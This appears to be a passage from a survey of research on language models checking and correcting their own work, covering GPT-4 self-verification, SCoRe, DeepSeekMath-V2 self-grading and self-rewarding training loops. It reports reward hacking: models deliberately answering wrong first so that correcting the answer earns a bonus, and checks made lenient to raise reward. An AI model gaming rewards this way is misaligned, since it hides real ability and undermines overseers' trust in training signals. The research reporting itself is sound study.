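| Right answers that GPT-4 accepted | 79.3% | 4.2% | 84.5% | 2.9% |
| Wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |
| Problems solved on the first attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Solved with GPT-4 as checker | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Solved with the program as checker | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
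| Solved with fresh attempts and the program | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Of the 500 colourings it judged, 24% were right, but only 17% of those it approved were right. It judged 72% of the colourings correctly, but rejecting all of them would have scored 76%, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge when most answers are wrong.

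In Game of 24, the judge looks much better than the one in the worked example, since it accepted right answers at nearly eight times the rate of wrong ones. But only 5% of first attempts were right, so at those rates fewer than three in ten of the answers it approved would be right. The loop did far worse than that, possibly for several reasons at once. GPT-4's criticisms often suggested incorrect solutions, which stayed in the context during later attempts. GPT-4 also contradicted itself when given expressions that equal 24, calculating 24 for 81.6% of them but marking only 79.1% as correct.

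Blocksworld was the only task in which self-checking helped, and there the judge accepted more than four in five right answers and fewer than one in five wrong ones. The program still did better, especially when it described GPT-4's first error, which raised the score to 87%. In the other tasks, explaining the error made little difference. Fresh attempts with a reliable checker did about as well as a conversation with feedback, so most of the improvement came from making many guesses and stopping when the checker accepted one.

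Stechly and colleagues object to the argument that a model should be able to check its own work because checking is easier than solving. They argue that checking is often easier for a program, but that this gives little reason to expect the same of a language model, which produces both its answer and its verdict by something closer to recalling similar text. Their results fit this view but don't establish how GPT-4 arrived at its verdicts. The study dates from 2024 and tested only GPT-4.

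### Finding the step that went wrong

To revise well, a model often needs to know where its mistake is, not only that it made one. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, human annotators without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth, matching brackets.

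Five models had to name the step with the first mistake or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct overall when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7% and GPT-3.5 at most 14.8%. Asking for more checks made the models worse on flawless solutions, because each extra check is another chance to reject a correct step. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, a flawless 12-step solution passes only 54% of the time.

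Tyen and colleagues next told PaLM 2 where its mistakes were. A program kept the steps before the mistake, had the model rewrite the faulty step until it changed, and let the model continue from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Restarting from the known mistake also made up to 11% of right answers wrong, since a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. Tyen and colleagues concluded that difficulty finding mistakes limits self-correction more than difficulty fixing them, which agrees with what Madaan and colleagues saw when they examined failed revisions.

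Even knowing exactly where the mistake is doesn't always help. On the object-tracking problems, restarting fixed 44% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. By the break-even formula for revision, restarting with these rates helps only if the model is less than about 87% accurate. The 6.7% is uncertain because it comes from three solutions out of 45.

The ability to find mistakes may be easier to teach than to elicit with a prompt. Tyen and colleagues trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 on marked solutions from four of the five tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each task. The smaller model outscored the larger one, which was only prompted, on four of the five tasks. On object tracking, it found 37.7% of the mistakes, compared with 18.0% for the larger model. Neither model reached the 60% to 70% at which, in the researchers' simulations, restarting from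 the suspected step generally began to help.

Newer models do better on this test. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) applied it to several reasoning models and concluded that they had begun to develop an ability to identify and reason about their own errors. That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test shows. PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, so a high score shows that a model can find mistakes in another model's work, and its own mistakes may be harder to see.

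### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson and colleagues studied simple facts, for which a model can recognise an answer that it cannot produce, as a person may pick out a name from a list without being able to recall it. They measured a different gap from Song's: the accuracy of a model's true-or-false verdicts minus the accuracy of its own answers. The two accuracies have different baselines, because random guessing gets half of the verdicts right but almost never produces the closing price of a stock index.

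GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were asked about events from 2002 to 2024 in topics with different amounts of coverage. For closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, which appear in many sources, the models could both state and confirm the answers to recent questions, so there was little gap between the two abilities. The gap lasted longer for basketball scores. For winning lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw, the gap did not fully close in any year, and in the earliest years the models could neither state nor confirm the answers.

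GPT 5.4 could state the final score of a 2013 basketball game half the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones. If it judged its own answers that well, 87% of those it accepted would be right, up from 50%. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers made the false scores by changing the real ones by up to ten points. A model already finds its own wrong scores plausible, so it may be less able to reject them.

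Davidson and colleagues offer a different explanation for Song's result on trivia. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and in most cases this gap closed with further training. By this explanation, a test on well-covered facts finds no gap because the models are already past that stage. This can only be part of the explanation, since Song's models got most of the trivia questions wrong. Some of those facts may have been too rare for the models either to state or to recognise. The tests also differed in that Song's models judged their own answers by the probability of a single word, while Davidson's wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

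When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to confirm the invented facts survived better than their ability to state them. When they trained the models on a changed version of each fact, the models switched to stating the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old. A self-training loop that used such a model as its judge could keep approving outdated answers.

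Asking the models to reason for longer did not make their verdicts much more useful for choosing between answers. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true statements and 36% of false ones at its low reasoning setting, and 90% and 39% at the medium setting. The extra reasoning made it accept more statements of both kinds, but it still accepted true ones at about 2.3 times the rate of false ones.

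### Favouring its own text

GPT 5.4 was too lenient as a judge in that test, but this wasn't self-preference, because the statements came from the researchers. Self-preference means rating one's own text above equally good text from someone else. To detect it, researchers have to compare a model's verdicts on its own work with its verdicts on other work of the same quality.

Random errors in a model's judgments cancel out over many verdicts, but self-preference pushes every verdict in the same direction, so voting doesn't remove it. If a model adds two points to the score of everything it writes, the order of its own answers doesn't change, and it can still pick the best of them. The bonus does harm when a loop compares the model's answer with one from outside, or stops revising once the score passes a threshold. It does more harm if it is largest for the answers most typical of the model,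 because selection then favours typical answers over right ones.

Song and colleagues found that when models scored their own GSM8K solutions out of ten, the most common score was ten for every model they examined. They called this self-bias and noted that Xu and colleagues (2024) had also observed it, in a study that, according to its title, found that self-refinement amplifies it. The scores are weaker evidence of bias than the label suggests, because the models scored only their own work and were told to give a ten whenever the answer and the reasoning were both correct, so many of the tens were deserved.

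Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested which summaries models preferred among those written by models and by people. Models tended to prefer their own, and those better at recognising their own writing had a stronger preference. The preference isn't universal. Davidson and colleagues mention earlier work in which models chose stronger models' answers over their own.

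*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested a related weakness by placing the same mistake either in a model's own answer or in a user's message. Many models corrected the user's mistake but left their own uncorrected. They could evidently recognise the error, so being better at spotting errors would not have been enough to fix this.

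## Training a model to check and correct itself

The models that left their own mistakes uncorrected in Tsui's test may only have lacked the habit of correcting themselves, which training can change. Prompting experiments show what models do when asked to revise, but provide little evidence about what they could learn. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model that became better at finding mistakes than a larger model they only prompted, an early sign that the skill can be taught. Training a model to correct itself still requires some way to judge whether its corrections are right.

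Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They believed it was the first method to produce a clear gain from intrinsic self-correction. The model answers a problem, is told there might be an error and asked to rewrite the solution, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset on its first attempt and only 41.4% on its second.

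### Why fine-tuning taught models to leave answers alone

Kumar and colleagues first tried two versions of ordinary fine-tuning. For STaR, they sampled many two-attempt conversations from the model, kept those in which a wrong answer became right, and trained the model on them. For Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problems and trained the model on the pairs, presenting each right answer as a revision of the wrong one.

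Training with STaR made revision worse. The trained model scored 55.4% on its first attempt and 41.2% on its second, probably because every training example showed an answer that needed changing. When the researchers added examples in which both attempts were right, the second attempt scored 54.0%, only 0.4 points above the first. A model trained with Pair-SFT scored 1.8 points higher on its second attempt than on its first. With examples in which both attempts were right added, it gained nothing, because it never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong in 500 problems.

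The researchers then measured how much text changed between the two attempts. The untrained model sometimes rewrote most of its answer, while the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Kumar and colleagues gave two reasons.

The first is that the training examples contained the starting model's mistakes, and a model's mistakes change as it learns. During Pair-SFT training, the model became steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the starting model, but worse at correcting its own attempts.

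The second reason, which they call behaviour collapse, also affects reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers it has just generated. A model can get a high reward for its second attempt by learning to revise, or by writing the best first answer it can and repeating it, and both strategies score equally well on the training problems. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, accuracy rose on both attempts but the gap between them did not grow.

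### Two stages and a reward for improvement

SCoRe reduces what a model can gain by repeating its first answer. In the first stage of training, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps first attempts close to what the model would have written before this training. The model therefore cannot raise its reward by improving its first answer and has to learn to revise.

In the second stage, the first and second attempts get rewards r₁ and r₂, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second attempt also gets a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive constant. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, set α to 10 when they repeated the training on other models. With that value, the total reward is 2 if the answer stays right, 11 if a wrong answer becomes right, −9 if a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 if both answers are wrong.

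Under this scheme, a model would get the most reward by deliberately getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it. The second stage limits this by keeping a milder penalty for straying from the starting model. Abbasloo and Cheng saw this behavior in their own experiments, which also rewarded corrections, so they checked that first answers had not become worse.

The table gives the results for SCoRe as percentages of all problems. The 500 mathematics problems come from MATH. For code, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of Python problems and tested it on the 164 problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex.

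| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The same after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, code | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| The same after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The share of right answers that the model spoiled fell from 30% to about 2%, so it mostly learned to leave right answers alone. In code, 7.3 points of the 9.2-point improvement came from fixing more wrong answers, which is better evidence that the model learned to correct mistakes. Both results rest on small numbers of problems,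 since revision after training gained a net 22 of 500 in mathematics and 20 of 164 in code.

A model trained only to get the first answer right would also improve, so it is a fairer baseline for SCoRe. Kumar and colleagues found that such a model solved 61.8% of the maths problems on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's final score. SCoRe also did well with equal sampling. A majority vote over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. Multi-agent debate had not beaten voting in that kind of comparison. Leaving out the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision.

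In SCoRe, the model wrote every answer and revision used in its training, which Kumar and colleagues describe as entirely self-generated data. The training still relied on external feedback, because a program compared the maths answers with an answer key and unit tests judged the code. The trained model needs neither when it revises an answer for a user, so its correction is intrinsic in use. The researchers trained it for only one round of revision.

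### Reflection within a single answer

SCoRe relies on a second instruction to start the revision. Long-reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out long working before they answer, and may return to an earlier step and try another approach as they go. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to do this but published few details of the training. DeepSeek, which published more, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding right answers. It reported that the model's solutions became longer and that the model began to re-examine its own steps without having been given examples of this.

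A reward for the final answer can teach a model to check its work, even though the reward doesn't measure checking. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times and takes a second look at an earlier step in eight of the attempts. Three of those eight are right, compared with one of the other eight. The weights are the same as in the earlier example of DeepSeek's scheme, about +1.7 for a right attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. The attempts with a second look average about +0.3 and the others about −0.3, so training makes second looks more common. But the reward applies to the whole solution, so in a right attempt, a second look that caught an error gets the same credit as one that needlessly repeated a correct step.

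*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reflection accomplishes by comparing the first candidate answer with the final one in solutions from eight reasoning models. It counted a reflection as corrective if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as confirmatory if the answer stayed the same. The paper concluded that the first candidate matters most. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if doubt prompted reflection. The method probably misses some useful checking, because a model may backtrack many times on a hard problem before it reaches any candidate answer.

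*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which aims to reduce excessive checking, uses a stricter test. A step counts as a successful repair only if it reveals an error in an earlier result, replaces it with a correct result, and introduces no new error. Any check that confirms the earlier result counts as unsuccessful. This is a sensible way to find wasted text but a harsh measure of checking in general. An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has still learned something if the second addition would have exposed a mistake.

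*S²R* (2025) found that existing models, when asked to verify an answer, tended to solve the problem again and compare the results. Agreement between the two solutions is only further evidence of what the model usually answers, and that answer may be wrong. S²R instead prompted models to check an answer without solving the problem again, and used a language model to discard invalid checks before training on the rest.

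*Trust, But Verify* (2025) calls the problem "superficial self-reflection" and rewards accurate checking directly. In each round of training, the model solves problems and judges its own solutions, and the program that marks the solutions also provides the reward for the judgments. This works because an answer key determines both whether a solution is right and whether the model's judgment of it is right.

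Models seem to need direct training in checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained in checking became much better judges of their own and other models' solutions. Models that practised only solving problems improved little as judges, and some became worse. The models trained in checking also needed much less text to solve a problem, which suggests that better judgment can replace some repeated checking.

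### A model that grades its own proofs

An answer key can't grade a proof, because a proof may reach the right conclusion by invalid steps, and many proof problems have no numerical answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers often declared wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious. They set out to build a reliable grader and then teach the proof-writing model to grade as strictly.

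DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from an online mathematics forum, mainly olympiad problems and others that explicitly asked for proofs. One of its existing models wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof got 0. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a grader to list the issues in a proof and score it. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s the expert's, so giving a fatally flawed proof 0.5 instead of 0 halved the reward.

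That reward depends on the score alone, and a grader can reject a flawed proof for an invalid reason. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which the problem asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 make (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48, but the solution under review gave 54. An untrained checker marked the solution incorrect and then endorsed 54 in its comments. A trained checker also rejected the solution, but its explanation described two factors as even "but not both divisible by 2", which is impossible. Neither explanation would help a model much in revising its solution.

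Shao and colleagues addressed this with a second grader, called a meta-verifier. Experts rated some of the first grader's reports on whether the faults listed in them were real and justified the score given to the proof. The researchers trained the meta-verifier on these ratings, then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were no less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the result is less independent than an expert assessment.

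The grader then trained the model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model could improve a proof when the grader pointed out faults, but tended to call its own proofs correct when they asked it to write and assess a proof in one go. They therefore required it to add a self-assessment to each proof and set the reward, for output in the required format, at

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

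Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the mark for the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0, but the same proof earns 0.24 if the model scores it 0 and accurately explains what is wrong. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes, and it earns more by admitting faults it can't fix than by hiding them.

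As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. To produce them, Shao and colleagues had the grader examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If enough reports of the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no report passed, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers sent doubtful cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human scorers, and the researchers said its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

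As with repeated votes on a verdict, this helps only with faults that the grader sometimes notices. If each examination has an independent one-in-ten chance of detecting a flaw, 64 examinations will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But a proof whose flaw the grader never notices would enter the next round of training as correct. The experts' spot checks guard against this, so the procedure reduces the need for human judgment but does not eliminate it.

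For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each proof 64 times, and rewrote the best ones to address the faults it had found. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then assessed the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results were gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

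The proofs the model completed had passed all 64 of its own checks, and it usually identified real faults in those it failed to complete. This is the strongest case so far of a model judging its own work well in a subject without an answer key. It is unclear how much of the success came from the training in self-assessment, since the model also used a huge amount of computation per problem. Shao and colleagues found that average proof scores rose with up to seven rounds of revision, but their own grader assigned those scores.

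### What the labels paid for

Every method so far that produced a clear gain used answer keys, unit tests or expert scores at some stage of training. This may be only because researchers had those signals available. Abbasloo and Cheng of Microsoft Research ran an experiment that separates the effect of practising self-correction from the effect of external grading.

One study tested how two models, Alibaba's open Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2 9B, respond when someone argues against their answers. Each model answered 327 questions, and 17 challengers, most of them other models, disputed each answer. Both models gave in too readily. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen kept its answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the challenger was right, Qwen accepted the correction 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%.

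In one training method, the model writes an answer, argues for an opposing answer in a separate conversation, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and then gives a final answer. A program checks the first answer, the final answer and the judgment against an answer key. The model earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer (or 2 if both the first and opposing answers were wrong), and 0.4 for a correct judgment. It loses half a point for abandoning a correct answer or rejecting a valid correction, and it earns nothing for the argument.

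After this training, Qwen kept 88.9% of its right answers when a challenger was wrong but accepted only 53.3% of valid corrections. Gemma kept 89.5% and accepted 55.4%. Part of the improvement therefore came from changing answers less often. To test whether this explained the whole improvement, the researchers used outside models as challengers and biased the untrained models until they switched as rarely as the trained ones. The untrained models still scored 4.4 to 12.4 points lower after a challenge, so the training had also taught the models which challenges to accept.

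Abbasloo and Cheng then kept the same exchange for Qwen but rewarded only the first answer. The model scored 61.8% after a challenge, no better than the untrained model's 62.8%, while the full method reached 73.5%. Practising the exchange did not teach the model to handle objections unless its response was also graded against the answer key. Who wrote the objections hardly mattered, since the average gain on nine public benchmarks was 5.1 points with a larger model as the opponent and 5.9 when the model wrote its own.

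This is good evidence that correction needs grading, but it doesn't show whether the grades must come from outside the model, because the experiment never replaced the answer key with the model's own verdicts. DeepSeekMath-V2 came closer to this in its last two rounds, but experts had already taught its graders how to score.

### How far the skill transfers

SCoRe's gains on code were measured on different problems from those used in training, so the model did more than memorize particular corrections. But the skill may be specific to the form of the exchange. When Abbasloo and Cheng trained their two models with SCoRe, average first-answer accuracy on the nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. After adjusting for the better first answers, they found that SCoRe changed how well the models handled the challengers by −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2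 for Gemma. Learning to respond to an instruction to look again had not prepared the models to respond to an argument. This doesn't contradict the results of Kumar and colleagues, who never tested for it.

Abbasloo and Cheng's own method carried over to opponents the models had not met in training, including some stronger than the models themselves, and to benchmarks in mathematics, code and general knowledge, all of which have answer keys. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards models for accepting useful criticism of their answers to science questions and penalises them for abandoning correct answers. It improved models with 4 and 9 billion weights in subjects including chemistry, but it too covers only questions whose answers a program can reliably judge.

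When there is no answer key, researchers need another way to score answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) has the model check its own answers against a list of requirements and learn from the result. The model tends to make the same errors when checking as when writing, and training can raise the reward simply by making the checks more lenient. To limit these problems, the researchers averaged several verdicts on each answer, penalised the model for too often marking unmet requirements as met, and kept training its checking on labelled examples.

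For creative and other open-ended writing, grading is even less objective. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains models to criticise drafts and uses a prompt to grade each criticism on whether it is specific, actionable, faithful to the draft and constructive, covers the main weaknesses, and puts the most important ones first. A criticism could meet all of these standards and still make the piece worse to read. In Tan and colleagues' translation experiments, models tended to pull a text toward the way they would have written it themselves, which suggests one way this could happen.

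*Illusions of reflection* (2025) reported systematic failures when models reflected on an open-ended task, and it tested whether second attempts repeat the kind of failure seen in the first. If they do, the model probably lacks the standard the task requires, and more practice at revising would not supply it. Practice would not supply missing facts either, and the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model's own feedback cannot identify them. A model could learn from labelled examples to doubt its recollection of an old lottery draw, and so decline to answer, but training in self-correction would not give it the winning numbers.

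## Training a model on its own ratings: self-rewarding language models

For requests that have no answer key, such as a wedding speech or a plan for a week in Lisbon, developers usually pay people to compare answers and train the model on their choices. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University argued that this limits a model by the amount and quality of the human judgments, and perhaps by the level of human performance. They proposed training the model on its own ratings instead. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted recursive training loop, because each round changes both the model that answers and the judge that rates the next round's answers.

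### How the loop runs

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people wrote answers to questions and ranked them. The first set, 3,200 questions with top-ranked answers, was used to train the model to follow instructions. The second, 1,630 examples of scored answers, was used to train it to score answers itself. Open Assistant has rankings but no scores, so the researchers had a model trained on the first set write a short justification and a score for each answer. They kept the examples in which the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

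They named the resulting model M1. Each round of self-rewarding then goes as follows:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new questions after reading eight sample ones.
2. M1 writes four answers to each question.
3. M1 marks every answer out of 5, three times over, and a program averages the marks.
4. The program pairs the answer with the highest average with the one with the lowest, and drops the question if they tie.
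5. DPO trains M1 on these preference pairs, which produces M2.

If four answers have average scores of 4.33, 4.00, 4.00 and 3.67 over three gradings, the model learns to prefer the first answer to the last because their total scores differ by two marks.

M1 produced 3,964 preference pairs for training M2. M2 then answered prompts and rated its own answers in the same way, producing 6,942 pairs for training M3. The paper counts three iterations, but only two used the model's own ratings, because M1 was trained only on the seed examples.

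The marking instructions build up a score one point at a time, as an answer is judged to be relevant, cover a substantial part of the question, be useful, be clear and well organised, and show expert knowledge. Yuan and colleagues got much worse results with an instruction that described five grades of quality and asked the model to pick one. With that version, a model trained only on the 3,200 answers put 26.6% of answer pairs in the same order as people had, compared with 65.1% for the additive version. The rankings it gave with the five-grade version had, on average, a slight negative correlation with the human ones.

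Without the marking examples, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs, because the model often failed to give a mark in the required format and the marks it did give converged on 4. The models still improved, but lagged far behind those trained with the marking examples. Learning from good answers alone didn't improve the model. When the researchers added 11,254 answers that the model had marked 5 out of 5 to its fine-tuning data, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with a baseline trained only on the human answers and lost 30%.

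### What two rounds changed

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| MT-Bench, mark out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K maths problems solved (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge science questions (%) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
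| Natural Questions, factual recall (%) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M3 won about twice as often as M1, and more often than Claude 2 (17.19%) or Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B (13.87%). On a separate set of 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2 to M1 in 55.5% of cases and M1 to M2 in 11.7%. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later models beat the baseline by wider margins.

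M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, which makes these wins harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues noted that judges tend to rate longer answers higher and that length may have contributed to the results, but they didn't measure how much. Later work uses an AlpacaEval score that adjusts for length, while this paper reports only the unadjusted one.

The gains also varied by subject. M3 did better than M1 on most kinds of AlpacaEval request but hardly improved on mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. M3 scored lower than M1 on seven of nine standard tests with fixed answers, and all seven scores fell in both rounds. On GSM8K, M3 solved about 34 fewer of the 1,319 problems. That would be weak evidence of a real decline by itself, but two successive drops on each of seven tests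 are harder to attribute to chance. Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as roughly stable, and add that five of the nine tests measure which of several given options has the highest probability under the model, which may be a poor guide to the answers it would write.

The model also became a better judge of answers written by people, though most of that improvement came before self-rewarding began. Training on the marking examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added 3.0 points. The test set had 541 marked answers, probably to about 190 questions, so those 3 points may come from only 15 or 20 pairs of answers. When the model gave an answer a perfect five, people had also ranked that answer top 41.5% of the time before self-rewarding, 44.3% after the first round and 43.2% after the second.

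The model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5.4 percentage points in the first round of training on its own ratings and by 5.1 in the second. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the improvement "likely saturates in realistic scenarios", but they stopped before reaching a plateau.

### Where the loop had help

The loop relied on two other models, in addition to the 3,200 human-written answers and the human rankings used to filter the marking examples. One of them, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the questions and had learned from more than a million human annotations. The loop probably didn't need Llama 2-Chat for this. When the researchers asked M1, M2 and M3 to write questions, all three did so in 30 out of 30 trials, although M2 and M3 tended to answer the questions too.

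The other was Claude 2, an Anthropic model, which the researchers used to decide when to stop each round of training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 training steps and had Claude 2 compare each copy's answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. Claude 2 never rated a training example, but its comparisons could end a round before the model learned too much from inaccurate ratings, so the loop was not strictly closed.

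M3 beat Llama 2-Chat, which has the same base model, on AlpacaEval using only a few thousand human-written or human-filtered examples. Longer responses may explain some of that margin, but the result is still good evidence that a model can improve a lot on open-ended requests with little human judgment.

### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model to give better answers, but its judging improves only as a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that this is one reason such loops soon stop improving, because a model trained by a judge that doesn't improve will quickly learn all it can from that judge or learn to exploit its flaws. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgments and picks the more accurate one.

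The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model already trained as an assistant, and first fine-tuned it on the marking examples from Yuan and colleagues. Each round used 5,000 prompts. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and marked every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answer whose marks varied most. The meta-judge then compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, because language models often favour whichever text they read first. The researchers ranked the judgments by the results, as chess players are ranked by their games. They used the best and worst judgments as a preference pair to train the model to judge, and used pairs of answers to train it to answer.

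Wu and colleagues also stopped the answers from growing longer. Suppose the best of the seven answers has an average score of 4.8, the worst has 3.8, and the length control is set to 0.3. The program treats every answer within 0.3 of the top score, from 4.5 up, as about equally good and picks the shortest of them as the preferred answer. It picks the longest answer between 3.8 and 4.1 as the rejected one. A setting of 0 switches the control off.

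Wu and colleagues ran four rounds. For comparison, they also ran plain self-rewarding with the same kind of length control. The AlpacaEval scores below adjust for length. The starting model had already learned from the marking examples.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding (%) | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding (%) | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
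| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding (%) | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding (%) | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| Judge's agreement with people, self-rewarding (%) | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Judge's agreement with people, meta-rewarding (%) | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Plain self-rewarding had nearly stopped improving by the fourth round, when it gained 0.6 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests. In the same round, meta-rewarding gained 4.0 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 on Arena-Hard. The gap between the two methods is inconclusive on Arena-Hard, where scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, but it is clearer on AlpacaEval. Average answer length hardly changed, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

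Wu and colleagues took the results as support for training the judge, but their measurements of the judge are mixed. It agreed with people most often after the second round and was back to where it began by the fourth, although the answers kept winning more comparisons. They suggest this happened because the human-written test answers became less and less like the model's own, which the judge marks in training. For answers from the original Llama-3 model, they used GPT-4's choices in place of human ones. When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with it 64.5% of the time after four rounds of meta-rewarding and 64.4% after four rounds of plain self-rewarding. The two judges did about equally well on that test, so better judging does not obviously explain the difference in the final scores.

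The researchers also changed the length control by hand between rounds, raising it from 0.32 to 0.4 for the last round of meta-rewarding. They didn't report win rates for lower settings. In the plain self-rewarding run, varying the setting between 0 and 0.3 changed the adjusted score by only about a point, so the increase probably explains little of the final gain, though a larger effect can't be ruled out.

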